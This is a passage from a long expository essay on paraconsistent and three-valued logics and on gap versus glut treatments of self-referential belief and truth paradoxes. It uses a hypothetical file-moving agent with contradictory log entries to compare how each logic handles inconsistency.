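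A less cautious strategy, Minimal Abnormality, considers only interpretations with no more contradictions than necessary. In this example, each has exactly one glut. If the glut is p or r, then s is simply false and t must be true. If the glut is s, then r is true. So "r or t" follows under Minimal Abnormality, although neither r nor t follows separately. Reliability does not give even "r or t", because it allows p and s to both be contradictory.

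No new information arrived between lines 6 and 9. The reasoner withdrew t only because it had examined its premises further. Batens (2002), in *On a Partial Decision Method for Dynamic Proofs*, calls this internal dynamics, unlike the more familiar case where new premises overturn an old conclusion. He distinguishes sentences derived at some stage of a proof from those "finally derived", whose status further reasoning cannot permanently change.

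This is a real loss for an agent that acts on proofs, because a finished classical proof settles that its conclusion follows from its premises. With quantifiers, adaptive logic has no general procedure that can confirm in finitely many steps that a conclusion is final, even when it is. According to Batens, the problem is in the worst case far harder than deciding whether a program halts. For propositional logic, he gives a procedure that always produces an answer. Elsewhere, the reasoner has what he calls a fallible but sensible estimate, and must decide on practical grounds whether to rely on it or keep reasoning.

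### The least inconsistent interpretation

Priest proposed a similar remedy using interpretations instead of proofs. An interpretation is a model of some premises if it gives them all designated values. Ordinary LP requires a conclusion to hold in every model of the premises, but minimally inconsistent LP requires it to hold only in those whose set of gluts is minimal, meaning that no other model's gluts form a proper subset of it.

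Suppose the premises are not-p and "p or q". Some models have no gluts, and in those p is false and q is true, so q follows. If the agent then learns p, every model must make p a glut. That alone makes "p or q" designated, so q can be false and no longer follows. Whenever the premises are consistent, the propositional logic gives exactly the classical conclusions. *Sequent-Type Calculi for Systems of Nonmonotonic Paraconsistent Logics* (2020) gives formal proof systems for this kind of reasoning.

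"As small as possible" could also mean "as few gluts as possible". *Minimal inconsistency-tolerant logics* (Straßer and Molick, 2025) gives premises that can be satisfied with either one glut, p, or two, q and s. Comparison by subsets allows both options, because neither set contains the other. Counting allows only the first, so the agent concludes that p is contradictory. Counting seems sensible if each glut is an independent fault, but less so if one faulty component could have caused both q and s.

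Minimally inconsistent LP proves more than LP, so it might make a theory trivial when LP does not. Priest called the property that rules this out "reassurance". It could fail if a theory had models but no least inconsistent one. Every sentence would then hold in all of the theory's least inconsistent models, because there would be none in which it failed, and the theory would be trivial.

Priest proved reassurance for propositional logic. In first-order logic, which deals with objects and their properties, whether reassurance holds depends on how one compares models. Priest originally compared only models with the same objects, and proved reassurance for languages with finitely many relation symbols and no function symbols. But this version lost some classical conclusions from consistent premises. For example, "something is P" and "something is not P" classically imply that there are two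 different things. In a one-object model of these premises, the object has to be both P and not P. No other one-object model of the premises is less inconsistent, so this one counts as minimally inconsistent, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

Crabbé (2011) showed in *Reassurance for the Logic of Paradox* that reassurance failed when Priest dropped the same-objects condition. Straßer and Molick adapt an example from Batens in which the search for a least inconsistent model can go on forever. For every number n from 2 upwards, the theory states that at least n different things are both P and not P. One model of this theory has the natural numbers as its objects, and every one of them is both P and not P. We can make 0 consistent and still satisfy the theory, because infinitely many gluts remain. We can then do the same for 1, then 2, and so on. Each model is less inconsistent than the one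 before, but the sequence never reaches a least inconsistent one.

There are two partial repairs. Crabbé (2012), in *Reassurance via Translation*, counts one model as less inconsistent than another only if it contains all the other's objects, and possibly more. He proves that this gives both reassurance and the classical conclusions from consistent premises, even with function symbols, as long as the language has no equality sign. Straßer and Molick instead compare models by their number of gluts. All the models in the sequence above have the same infinite number, so none counts as less inconsistent than another. Straßer and Molick prove that this gives reassurance in languages with equality but without function symbols.

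These results don't directly cover an agent that reasons about its own proofs, because arithmetic is usually written with both equality and function symbols. Crabbé thinks reassurance is likely to fail in languages with both, on any reasonable way of comparing models. A designer could rewrite the functions as relations and count gluts, but the guarantee for propositional logic may not carry over unchanged.

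Beall (2012), in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, argues that even a successful proof would guarantee too little, because avoiding triviality rules out only the worst case of reasoning from a true theory to an untrue one. Take the premise "either p is both true and false, or r". It has models in which no sentence is both true and false, and r is true in all of them, so minimally inconsistent LP concludes r. But if p really is both true and false, the premise is true even when r is false, and the logic has led from a true theory to an untrue one.

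One could answer that the stronger logic is safe for a theory that contains at least one disjunct of every disjunction in it. Beall replies that LP already puts "A or not-A" into every theory, so a theory of this kind would contain at least one of A and not-A for each A, and the stronger logic would have nothing left to add.

This objection is most serious for dialetheists. Someone who thinks every contradiction in an agent's store is a mistake can accept the step to r. But Beall also notes that the logic does not allow conclusions to be chained freely, which matters for any agent built from several modules. "(p and not-p) or r" follows from "p and not-p", and r follows from "(p and not-p) or r" alone, yet r does not follow from "p and not-p". If one module passes on "(p and not-p) or r" without the contradiction it came from, the next module will conclude r, whatever r is.

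### Reasoning within consistent chunks

A fourth approach keeps classical logic and restricts which premises the agent may use together. In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor based one such method on maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent parts of the store that would become inconsistent if the agent added any other stored sentence. The agent reasons classically inside each subset, so it never combines A with not-A. Batens (2001) proved that the consequence relations built in this way are adaptive logics, so this approach is closer to the previous ones than it appears.

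The agent must still decide what to do when the subsets disagree. It can boldly accept whatever follows from at least one subset, or cautiously accept only what follows from all of them. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024), an updated version of a 1992 paper, takes the cautious option but lets the designer rank premises by reliability. The method goes through the premises from most to least reliable and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. If the ranking leaves some comparisons open, the method repeats this for every way of completing the ranking and accepts only what follows in every case.

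Roos's reasoner also stores the premises that support each derived sentence. When it derives a contradiction, it can trace the premises involved and withdraw the least reliable one. It can restore that premise if a later withdrawal removes the conflict.

Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch developed a method that fits the preface paradox well. They measure how inconsistent a set is by the smallest number of consistent groups it can be divided into. Wilder's claims are consistent by themselves, so the claims and his admission of error need only two groups. A conclusion is acceptable if, for every division into two consistent groups, at least one group entails it. Each of Wilder's claims passes this test, but their conjunction does not. The agent can still combine claims to some extent. Of any three claims, two must fall into the same group, so the agent may conclude that at least two of the three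 are true. This is more useful than Kyburg's complete refusal to combine beliefs.

Strict separation is sometimes too restrictive, because useful reasoning can draw on both sides of a contradiction. Early calculus, for example, differentiated x² by dividing (x + dx)² − x² by an infinitesimal dx, which requires dx not to be zero. This gives 2x + dx, and setting dx to zero then gives 2x. Bryson Brown and Priest's method, Chunk and Permeate, puts the two assumptions about dx in separate chunks and lets only specified results pass between them. It lets 2x + dx pass but blocks the assumption that dx is not zero. An agent's planner and monitoring routine could exchange results under similar rules, but the designer would have to choose those rules because the logic does not supply them.

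### The same self-model in three logics

Suppose the file-moving agent's self-model has five entries:

1. My planner checked this step.
2. My planner did not check this step.
3. Either my planner checked this step or a person must approve it.
4. My planner is not using the old server list.
5. Either my planner is using the old server list or its file count is correct.

Entries 1 and 2 contradict each other, and entries 4 and 5 have nothing to do with the conflict. There are two maximal consistent subsets, one without entry 1 and one without entry 2. The methods give these results:

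| Conclusion | LP | Adaptive logic | Every subset | Some subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My planner checked this step | yes | yes | no | yes |
| My planner did not check this step | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Both of these together | yes | yes | no | no |
| The file count is correct | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A person must approve this step | no | no | no | yes |
| The old files are safe to delete | no | no | no | no |

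All the methods avoid the arbitrary conclusion in the last row. LP is too weak, since it cannot conclude that the file count is correct, although no evidence casts doubt on either premise. Adaptive logic can draw that conclusion, because nothing suggests that the entry about the server list is contradictory. Minimally inconsistent LP agrees with adaptive logic on every row.

The most important row is probably the one about human approval. Batens explains that adaptive logic blocks this kind of conclusion because "A or B" may be just a weakened form of A, as in the four-line proof. Here, though, entry 3 might be a standing rule that the designers wrote. The entry alone doesn't show which case applies, so under adaptive logic the agent loses a conclusion that would have made it more careful. With a ranking like Roos's that puts the monitor's reports above the planner's, the agent would drop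 entry 1 and conclude that a person must approve the step.

Accepting whatever follows from some subset also gives that conclusion, but it is unsafe for an agent that stores its results as new premises. Suppose the agent starts with only A and not-A. The subset containing A entails "A or B" for any B. If the agent stores that sentence without recording its source, a new maximal consistent subset will contain not-A and "A or B", which together entail B. In two rounds, the agent has reproduced the four-line proof that a contradiction entails everything. Recording the supporting premises, as Roos does, prevents this because "A or B" is still marked as depending on A.

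### Is explosion harmless if belief is not closed?

All of these methods change or restrict the agent's logic. Another proposal is to keep the logic unchanged and deny that an agent must believe everything its beliefs entail. Shaffer (2013) points out in *Epistemic paradox and the logic of acceptance* that explosion is a claim about what follows from what. Concluding that an agent with contradictory beliefs believes everything also requires a closure principle, such as "if an agent believes p and believes that p implies q, then it believes q". People who contradict themselves without believing everything might not satisfy such a principle.

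Shaffer instead keeps closure for belief and distinguishes belief from a weaker attitude, acceptance, to which closure does not apply. He argues that people considering a paradox typically accept its premises without believing them, so they are not committed to believing every sentence. His approach also preserves classical logic, and he counts it as an advantage that it changes so little.

This is a good solution for an agent that knows it is examining a paradox. It can keep the liar sentence and the arguments about it in a separate area and draw no ordinary conclusions from them. But the file-moving agent stored both reports about its planner as ordinary beliefs and may not have noticed the conflict. It has no reason to move either report to a separate area.

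Dropping closure, the assumption that an agent believes everything its beliefs entail, would also cover conflicts the agent hasn't noticed. People very plausibly don't believe everything their beliefs entail, but dropping closure is less helpful for an automated prover, which can give a spurious answer without deriving everything else. Whether the prover finds a spurious proof would depend on its search order and the time available, so a faster computer could make its answers less reliable. A designer could restrict the search, for instance by requiring every proof to use the query. But those restrictions would then determine what the agent infers from a contradiction, so they would need the same scrutiny as a logic.

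A prover that uses a paraconsistent logic cannot derive every sentence from a contradiction, however long it searches. This is easy to prove for LP. We can assign the value b to every atomic sentence (one with no logical parts) that occurs anywhere in the agent's store. Every stored sentence then has the value b, however complicated it is. We can also assign the value f to an atomic sentence that does not occur in the store. All the premises are then designated and this sentence is not, so it does not follow from them. If the store contains nothing about the old files, the prover cannot use LP to prove that they are safe to delete.

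In practice, a file-moving agent's store will contain some information about the old files. It might contain the rule "if my planner checked this step, the old files are safe to delete", and another that they are not safe if the planner did not check it. If the logic's conditional allows detachment, an agent that believes the planner both did and did not check the step will conclude both that the files are safe to delete and that they are not. The contradiction has then spread, but only to a question whose answer depends on whether the planner checked the step.

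## Should a paradoxical belief about oneself count as both true and false, or as neither?

Better records could show which of the file-moving agent's two log entries is mistaken, but they would not help Agent Alpha with β, the sentence "Alpha does not believe that β is true". Caie argues that Alpha can satisfy all of his norms if classical logic fails for some statements about what Alpha believes. β could then be either a gap (neither true nor false) or a glut (both true and false). The two proposals use nearly identical mathematics, so the choice between them has to depend mostly on what an agent would do with each.

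### One set of tables, two standards

K3 uses the same truth tables as LP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these are essentially the tables of Stephen Kleene's logic, in which the middle value meant "neither". We can write 1 for "true only", 0 for "false only" and ½ for the middle value, which leaves its interpretation open. Not-A then has the value 1 minus the value of A. The two logics differ only in that K3 designates just 1, while LP designates both 1 and ½. In the terminology of *ST and TS as Product and Sum* (2024), K3 preserves strict truth and LP preserves tolerant truth.

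That one difference has large effects:

| Principle | K3 | LP |
|---|---|---|
| "A or not-A" always holds | no | yes |
| A and not-A entail every B | yes | no |
| "A or B" and not-A entail B | yes | no |
| A and "not-A or B" entail B | yes | no |
| B entails "(A and B) or not-A" | no | yes |

If A has the value ½, then "A or not-A" also has the value ½, which counts as true in LP but not in K3. In K3, as in classical logic, a contradiction entails everything (explosion), because A and not-A never both have the value 1. K3 therefore doesn't help an agent with two contradictory log entries.

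The two columns mirror each other because an inference from A to B is valid in K3 exactly when the inference from not-B to not-A is valid in LP. This holds because a sentence has a value below 1 exactly when its negation has a value of at least ½. Middelburg describes the same relation between versions of K3 and LP that add a conditional, and traces every difference between those versions to the interpretation of the third value.

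### Kripke's construction

The tables alone don't show that a language can contain its own truth predicate. Saul Kripke showed how to build such a language in 1975, and *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) reviews the version that uses the strong Kleene tables. The construction starts with a language that lacks the word "true", in which every sentence has the value 1 or 0. It then adds the word and gives every sentence of the form "A is true" the value ½. At each later stage, "A is true" takes the value that A had at the stage before.

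Let P be "the planner ran", and suppose that it did. Let Q be "P is true", R be "Q is true", and L be the liar sentence "L is not true".

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| R | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| L | ½ | ½ | ½ |

A value can change from ½ to 1 or 0, but never back. The process continues through infinitely many stages, carrying earlier results forward, until no values change. At this fixed point, "A is true" has the same value as A for every sentence A. The value of L must therefore equal 1 minus itself, so it is ½.

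The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", also stays at ½, but for a different reason. It could consistently have any value, and Kripke's method yields other fixed points that give it 1 or 0. So the middle value covers both sentences that cannot have a classical value and sentences that could have one, though nothing determines which.

Caie stresses that everything so far is fairly simple mathematics and that the numbers carry no philosophical meaning. A gap theorist asserts only sentences with the value 1 at the fixed point, and so asserts neither L nor its negation. A glut theorist asserts every sentence with a value of at least ½, and so asserts both L and its negation. Either theorist can infer A from "A is true" and "A is true" from A.

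Beall and Ripley's *Analetheism and dialetheism* also describes a hybrid position, in which someone uses LP and is willing to assert sentences with the middle value, but takes those sentences to have no truth value. What the middle value means is therefore a separate question from whether to assert a sentence that has it, and an agent's behaviour depends mainly on whether it asserts such sentences.

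### Three solutions for Alpha

To extend this treatment to belief, Caie represents Alpha's belief state as a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be as far as Alpha is concerned. Sentences can have the middle value, ½, in these worlds. "Alpha believes A" takes the lowest value that A has in any of them. The simplest model has only one world, so "Alpha believes that β is true" has the same value as β. But β is the negation of that sentence, so both must be ½. "Alpha believes that it believes that β is true" is then also ½, and so on for higher levels of belief.

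Caie's norms and assumptions are conditionals, and "not-A or B" is too weak to express them in K3, where even "not-A or A" fails when A has the value ½. He therefore uses a stronger conditional from the philosopher Hartry Field. Roughly, "if A then B" has the value 1 when A's value is never higher than B's. With this conditional, the model gives the value 1 to the relevant instance of the T-schema, to Alpha's perfect access in both directions, and to the claim that if Alpha believes something, it does not believe the negation. Alpha also believes everything that follows from its beliefs. So Caie has both found a faulty step in the argument against Alpha and described an agent that meets the whole specification.

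The gap theorist blocks the argument by refusing to accept "either Alpha believes that β is true or it does not". Each alternative still leads to a contradiction, but the theorist has no reason to think that one of them must hold. To express this position, the theorist has to decline to assert either alternative, or use Field's conditional to define an operator meaning "it is indeterminate whether". Saying "Alpha neither believes it nor fails to believe it" would not work, because in K3 that is equivalent to saying that Alpha both does and does not believe it.

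A gap theorist must give up more than excluded middle, because Caie gives a version of the liar argument that doesn't use it. Suppose L is true. Then L is not true, because that is what L says. The supposition has led to its own negation, so L is not true. But this is what L says, so L is true after all. To block the argument, a gap theorist must reject the rule that a supposition is false if it leads to its own negation. Intuitionists, who reject excluded middle for other reasons, accept that rule, so their logic does not solve the paradox.

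The supervaluationist keeps excluded middle by giving a sentence the value 1 if it would be 1 under every way of replacing the middle values with 1 or 0. "Alpha believes that β is true or it does not" gets the value 1 even though neither half does. Proof by cases fails, which is the rule that if a conclusion follows from A and also from B, it follows from "A or B". An absurdity would follow if either half had the value 1, but neither does, so the true disjunction does not lead to the absurdity. This approach keeps every classical law and every classical inference from premises to a conclusion, but it loses some forms of reasoning from suppositions. Caie warns against underestimating this loss, because people reason from suppositions all the time.

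The glut theorist accepts excluded middle, proof by cases and the conclusion that Alpha both believes and does not believe that β is true. This makes Alpha's state itself contradictory, not just the content of its beliefs. The only step left to reject is the inference from this contradiction to every other claim.

Caie argues that a glut theorist cannot avoid this by dropping Consistency and letting Alpha believe both β and its negation. He says that even a glut theorist should apply Consistency wherever classical logic holds, so an exception for β makes sense only if β is both true and false. Since β is equivalent to "Alpha does not believe that β is true", Alpha would again both have and lack the belief. If we read Caie's model as a glut theorist does, Alpha already believes β's negation too. Alpha satisfies Consistency only because it also does not believe the negation, which is probably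 not what anyone wanted from the norm.

| | Gap | Supervaluation | Glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts "Alpha believes β is true or it does not" | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps proof by cases | yes | no | yes |
| Concludes not-A if A leads to not-A | no | no | yes |
| Keeps disjunctive syllogism | yes | yes | no |
| Blocks explosion | no | no | yes |

### What each view costs an agent

An agent that treats paradoxical sentences as gaps never has to believe a contradiction. It can reason by elimination and treat any contradiction it finds as a sign of error. However, K3 does not in general support proof by refutation, the method that many theorem provers use, because the query might have the middle value, in which case neither it nor its negation is assertible. Nicolai (2022), in *Gaps, gluts, and theoretical equivalence*, points out that moving from a classical theory of truth to its K3 counterpart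 also loses a significant amount of mathematical induction on properties that involve truth.

The main attraction of gluts is that the agent can assert what it derives. The argument that L is both true and not true uses only steps the agent would accept about anything else, and a glut theorist can accept them all here too. The theorist can also state what is peculiar about L by asserting "L and not-L", whereas in plain K3 no sentence distinguishes L from ordinary sentences.

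However, gluts weaken detachment, the inference from A and "if A then B" to B. *Free of Detachment* (Beall, 2013) describes the standard complaint that theoretical work depends on this inference. There are two partial answers. First, Field's conditional allows detachment even when the middle value is designated, so an agent could use it for rules it needs to apply. Second, LP still lets the agent move from A and "not-A or B" to "B, or A is contradictory". If the agent has good reason to think that A is not contradictory, it can then act on B, though that last step goes beyond LP.

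All these losses are smaller than they look if paradoxes are the only source of trouble. In Kripke's construction, a sentence that never mentions truth always has the value 1 or 0, so the agent can reason classically about servers and files. Caie's models of belief are similar. But an agent can't always tell from the wording which sentences are paradoxical, as the sentence on the blackboard in room 101 showed.

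For β itself, treating the belief as neither true nor false seems to have fewer drawbacks. An agent that asserts both β and its negation adds two premises to all its later reasoning, and every rule that mentions β may then apply in both directions. An agent that asserts neither avoids this but loses some proofs about itself, though few tasks are likely to depend on them.

### Does anything separate gaps from gluts?

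Terence Parsons argued in 1990 that gap and glut accounts face parallel problems, so an objection to one can usually be turned into an objection to the other. *First Degree Entailment, Symmetry and Paradox* (Restall, 2017) gives strong formal evidence for this, using an operation that Richard and Valerie Routley introduced in the 1970s. The operation turns any assignment of the four FDE values (only true, only false, both or neither) into a new one, in which a sentence is true if it was not false before, and false if it was not true before. Sentences that were only true or only false keep their values, but every gap becomes a glut and every glut becomes a gap. Restall shows that this works for every sentence built with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some".

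The parallel extends to assertion and denial. In *Assertion, Denial, Accepting, Rejecting, Symmetry and Paradox* (2015), Restall observes that gap theorists make some denials that they cannot express with "not". For example, they deny L but will not assert not-L. Glut theorists use "not" in some sentences without denying anything, as when they assert not-L without denying L.

Nicolai proves a still closer match between two theories that use classical logic and differ only about truth. In the first, no sentence is both true and false, but some are neither. In the second, every sentence is true or false, and some are both. The two theories contradict each other, but replacing "true" with "not false" and "false" with "not true" turns any theorem of the first into a theorem of the second, and vice versa. Making the replacement twice gives a sentence equivalent to the original.

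The fact that the two theories translate into each other doesn't show that they are the same. The one-sentence theories "orchids are flowers" and "lions are cats" also translate into each other, but they differ in meaning. Nicolai's two theories also differ in what they imply about their own axioms and about detachment. The gap theory proves that detachment never leads from truths to an untruth, but it implies that some instances of its own axioms are untrue. The glut theory implies that all its axioms are true, but it proves that detachment can lead from truths to an untruth. The result also doesn't carry over directly to theories that use K3 and LP, because this kind of translation compares theories that share a logic. Nicolai thinks a suitable substitute may not be hard to devise.

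The symmetry between gluts and gaps matters less for an agent than for a philosopher comparing theories, because it depends on treating acceptance and denial as equally important. A typical reasoning program stores only what it accepts, so a sentence that is neither true nor false (a gap) leaves no entry, while one that is both (a glut) leaves two, the sentence and its negation. Renaming "true" as "not false" would therefore change which sentences the program stores and reasons from, not just the notation.

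### Can a program half-store a belief?

All three solutions require "Alpha believes that β is true" to have an unusual logical status, which is hard to accept if a belief is an entry that is either in memory or not.

Caie turns this worry into an argument against atomistic accounts of belief, on which every belief corresponds to a separate inner state with exactly that content. On such an account, there is a particular memory state that Alpha is in if and only if it believes that β is true. Suppose that the claim that Alpha has this belief has the value ½, and that claims about its memory always have the value 1 or 0. If the memory claim has the value 1, then "if memory is in that state, Alpha has the belief" has an antecedent with a higher value than its consequent, so it has the value 0 under Field's conditional. If the memory claim has the value 0, the converse conditional fails for the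 same reason. So no memory state matches the belief. The argument applies to both gap theorists and glut theorists, and Caie gives a version for supervaluationists.

One way out, which Caie leaves open, is to say that it can be vague whether a system is in a given state, and that classical logic fails for vague claims. This does not look promising for a program. It may be unclear what counts as the agent's store, for instance if one server holds a copy of β and another does not. But once someone has listed which servers hold it, no further fact is left to be indeterminate.

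Caie prefers a holistic account, on which a belief state as a whole divides the possibilities into those it allows and those it excludes. "Alpha believes A" means that A holds in every possibility the state allows, and no separate item in Alpha's head needs to correspond to A. If A has the middle value in those possibilities, so does the claim that Alpha believes A, even though Alpha's physical state is classical.

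Caie then argues that rationality favours the holistic account. On David Lewis's view of the mind, words like "belief" refer to whatever states best fit our ordinary theory of belief, and that theory treats people as largely rational. Alpha can be fully rational only if the holistic account is right, so that account fits the theory better. Caie finds this argument plausible but admits that one could reasonably reject its principles.

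The argument has little force for a program that keeps its beliefs as a list of sentences. Its designers know what they mean by "the program believes A", so they don't need to choose the most flattering interpretation. If β is the sentence "β is not in the list", then β is true when it is absent from the list and false when it is present, so it is never both or neither. The program still can't satisfy all the norms at once. It should probably leave β out, and its designers should accept that it will then fail to believe something true about itself.

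A program could also be holistic, storing a set of possibilities and answering "do I believe A?" by checking A in each one. For β the check could return "indeterminate", but it would be an ordinary fact about the program that it returned this and not "yes" or "no". Caie's account better fits a system that has no list of sentences and whose beliefs we work out from its behaviour as a whole, because such a system has no entry to look up.

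Knowledge is easier to reconcile with classical memory. Suppose an agent knows A exactly when A is true and the agent meets some other condition, such as having a justified belief in A. Whether the agent meets that condition may be a definite fact. If the agent does meet it and A has the value ½, then "the agent knows A" has the lower of 1 and ½, which is ½. Now take the knower sentence κ, "Alpha does not know that κ is true". If Alpha does not meet the other condition for κ, then κ is true but unknown. If Alpha does meet it, κ and the claim that Alpha knows κ both get ½, because of κ itself and not because of Alpha's memory.

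Degrees of belief allow an answer that avoids half-stored states. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) discusses a sentence much like β′, which is true if and only if the agent's credence in it is below 0.5. Bowen argues that the agent should suspend judgement, and represents this definite attitude by a whole set of credences instead of a single one. A program could easily store such a set, for example as a lower and an upper number. The agent gives up the requirement of a single coherent probability, which is arguably a smaller sacrifice than giving up classical logic for its own memory. Bowen recognises that sentences about the set itself cause new problems, and for those the thesis does appeal to indeterminate attitudes.

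### Missing and conflicting information

Gaps and gluts also have a more everyday use, describing what an agent's information supports. In this use, which one is right depends on what is wrong with the information.

If the file-moving agent has no record of whether the planner checked a step, it lacks information, but it has no reason to doubt that the planner either checked the step or did not. Suppose the agent has one rule to send a report if the planner checked the step, and another to send a report if the planner did not. The sensible method, which is just classical reasoning, is to consider every way of completing the record and accept what holds in all of them, so the agent should send the report. A K3 agent that waits for one rule or the other to apply will do nothing. Treating the claim itself as neither true nor false makes more sense if there is no fact to discover, as with the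 truth-teller.

If the log contains conflicting reports, K3 is the wrong choice, because it lets the agent derive any conclusion from them. LP prevents this, but it cannot represent the absence of information, since every sentence must be true, false or both. An agent that used LP's values to describe its records would have to classify a step with no entry as supported by its records, opposed by them or both.

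FDE can represent both situations in the same log, but it has the weaknesses of K3 and LP as well as their strengths. Middelburg describes a four-valued logic that can simulate LP with its added conditional if one adds "A or not-A" as a premise for every atomic sentence involved. A designer could recover some of what is lost by adding this premise only for sentences that certainly have an answer, such as "The planner checked this step", and not for the truth-teller.

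FDE is less helpful with the liar. It allows L to be either a gap or a glut, and in some models some paradoxical sentences are gaps and others are gluts. An agent could remain undecided, a position Parsons called agnostaletheism. But Restall proves that an undecided agent accepts exactly the same sentences as one that has chosen gaps. The undecided agent accepts only sentences that hold on both readings, and changing gluts into gaps never makes a new sentence true.

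The agents differ in what they rule out. An agent that has chosen gaps can rule out "L and not-L", because no assignment without gluts makes it true. The undecided agent cannot, because the sentence would be true if L were a glut. A program that stores only accepted sentences therefore cannot record that it is undecided. It would need a second list, of the sentences it has ruled out, and a norm for deciding what belongs on it.

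## Do the paradoxes return in a stronger form?

A second list, for sentences the agent has ruled out, would let the agent say more about the liar sentence L, "L is not true". But each new way to classify L also provides words for a new paradox. Beall (2007), in *Prolegomenon to future revenge*, illustrates this with a theorist who puts L in an invented category, "bugger". If every bugger is untrue, then L is untrue. That is what L says, so L is both true and untrue. If a bugger need not be untrue, consider the sentence "this sentence is either not true or a bugger". If it is true, it is either both true and untrue or a true bugger. If it is untrue or a bugger, then what it says is correct, so it is also true. The theorist must accept either a contradiction or a true bugger, which is awkward if buggers are meant to be defective sentences that nobody should accept.

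Logicians call these new cases revenge paradoxes. They arise for gaps and gluts alike.

### Revenge for gaps

A gap theorist wants to say that L is neither true nor false, but in K3 that claim has the middle value, ½, just as L does, so the theorist cannot assert it. Field therefore uses his conditional to define an operator D, where DA ("determinately A") means "A, and it is not the case that if A then not-A". Since L and not-L have the same value, "if L then not-L" holds, so the theorist can assert that L is not determinately true.

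Now let M be the sentence "M is not determinately true". Caie gives the argument:

1. Suppose M. Field's logic allows the step from any sentence to "determinately" that sentence, so M is determinately true. But M says that it isn't.
2. Suppose not-M. Then M is determinately true, so it is true, so M holds after all.
3. Either M or not-M, so there is a contradiction.

Field rejects line 3, because excluded middle can fail for claims about determinacy too. He can't say that M is not determinately true, since that is M itself, but he can say that it is not *determinately* determinately true. Someone can then write "this sentence is not determinately determinately true", which Field classifies with three uses of the operator. The sequence of operators continues past every finite number, and Lui (2019), in *Expressive Limitations and the Liar's Revenge*, sets out the proof that each paradoxical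 sentence built at one stage is always classified at the next.

The drawback is that no single operator covers everything wrong with paradoxical sentences. Suppose we add an operator S, where "S(A)" has the value 1 if A does and 0 otherwise. The sentence "it is not the case that S(this sentence)" cannot have any value. If its value is 1, it must be 0, and if its value is less than 1, it must be 1. Field's theory stays consistent only because its language lacks S.

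Field replies that nobody has shown that S makes sense. "Has the value 1" is a sharp notion, but it describes a mathematical model, and models leave things out. For example, if a natural model of set theory contains no inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite numbers, the sentence "there are inaccessible cardinals" has the value 0 in the model even if it is true. So a sharp line between value 1 and everything else in the model doesn't imply a sharp line between determinate truth and everything else. Lui answers that the idea of a sharp line doesn't come from models. The philosopher P. F. Strawson held that sentences with false presuppositions are neither true nor false, and anyone who understands this seems to understand that such sentences are simply not true.

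Lui has the better case about ordinary language, but a program differs because it can look up whether a sentence has the value 1 in its records. The sentence "This sentence does not have the value 1 in my records" is a version of Alpha's sentence β, "Alpha does not believe that β is true". It has an ordinary truth value, but the program cannot record that value correctly.

### Revenge for gluts

The corresponding problem for gluts concerns the word "only". Let N be the sentence "N is only false", where "only false" means false and not true.

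1. N is true or false.
2. Suppose N is true. Then what it says holds, so it is false and not true.
3. Suppose N is false. In LP with an unrestricted truth predicate, "N is false" always has the same value as "N is not true", so N is false and not true. That is N itself, so N is true.
4. Either way, N is true, false and not true.

Priest accepts the conclusion. Lui quotes him as saying that a contradiction of this kind "obviously does not sink a dialetheic solution". Priest allows the metatheory, the theory that specifies which sentences are true, false or both, to be inconsistent in the same way as the sentences it describes. This reply is at least principled, because a dialetheist has good reason to avoid a classical metatheory. Anyone who describes the truth values in one can construct a revenge paradox there.

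But then "only" no longer does its job. The table shows what happens when a glut theorist tries to say that a sentence is only true:

| A | "A" is true | "A" is false | "A" is true and not false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the same as the second, so adding "and not false" has no effect. Since L has the value ½, which LP designates, the glut theorist has to assert that L is true and not false. An agent that uses LP cannot mark "the planner ran" as an ordinary truth by calling it "true and not false", because that description also applies to the liar.

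### The danger of a consistency operator

The consistency operator ∘ looks like the obvious remedy. In LP, we can define ∘A to have the value 1 when A is 1 or 0, and 0 when A is ½. "A and ∘A" is then designated only when A is true and not also false.

But the operator also lets the agent define a new negation, ~A, as "not-A and ∘A". "A or ~A" is always designated. A and ~A are never designated together, so together they entail everything. Beall proves that a language with an unrestricted truth predicate and proof by cases becomes trivial if it contains an operator with both properties. To see why, let P be the sentence ~(P is true).

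1. Either P is true or ~(P is true).
2. Suppose P is true. Then what P says holds, so ~(P is true). Together these entail everything.
3. Suppose ~(P is true). That is P itself, so P is true. Again, everything follows.
4. So everything follows.

If a designer lets an agent tag sentences as consistent and use that tag inside sentences about truth, the agent's theory can become trivial before the agent reads any data. Explosion returns even though the rules for "not", "and" and "or" are unchanged.

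Lui identifies one exception. The proof requires P to be the very sentence ~(P is true), or at least interchangeable with it. If only LP's material biconditional links the two, P can have the value ½ while ~(P is true) has the value 0, because the biconditional then has the value ½, which counts as true. The theory is not trivial, but the agent can assert P without being able to assert what P is supposed to express. Lui reports an objection from the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck that such a sentence isn't really self-referential. The exception is also of little use to a program, because a program that can substitute one string into another can build a sentence containing a name for that exact sentence.

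### Curry's paradox

All the paradoxes so far involve negation, which may suggest that an agent is safe if its negation is weak enough. Haskell Curry published a paradox in 1942 that does without it. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then the old files are safe to delete". Priest gives the argument in the journal Inference (2021), here with the file-moving agent's example:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
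|---|---|---|
| 1 | C is true if and only if (if C is true, then the files are safe) | T-schema |
| 2 | If C is true, then (if C is true, then the files are safe) | from 1, left to right |
| 3 | If C is true, then the files are safe | from 2, by contraction |
| 4 | C is true | from 1, right to left, and 3, by detachment |
| 5 | The files are safe | from 3 and 4, by detachment |

Contraction is the rule that takes us from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". It looks harmless, since it only removes a repeated condition. The argument contains no contradiction and never uses explosion, and any other sentence could replace "the files are safe". A dialetheist can accept the liar argument and its conclusion, but nobody can accept this one, because it proves everything. Blocking explosion is therefore not enough. (With provability in place of truth, the same pattern of reasoning leads to Löb's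 theorem.)

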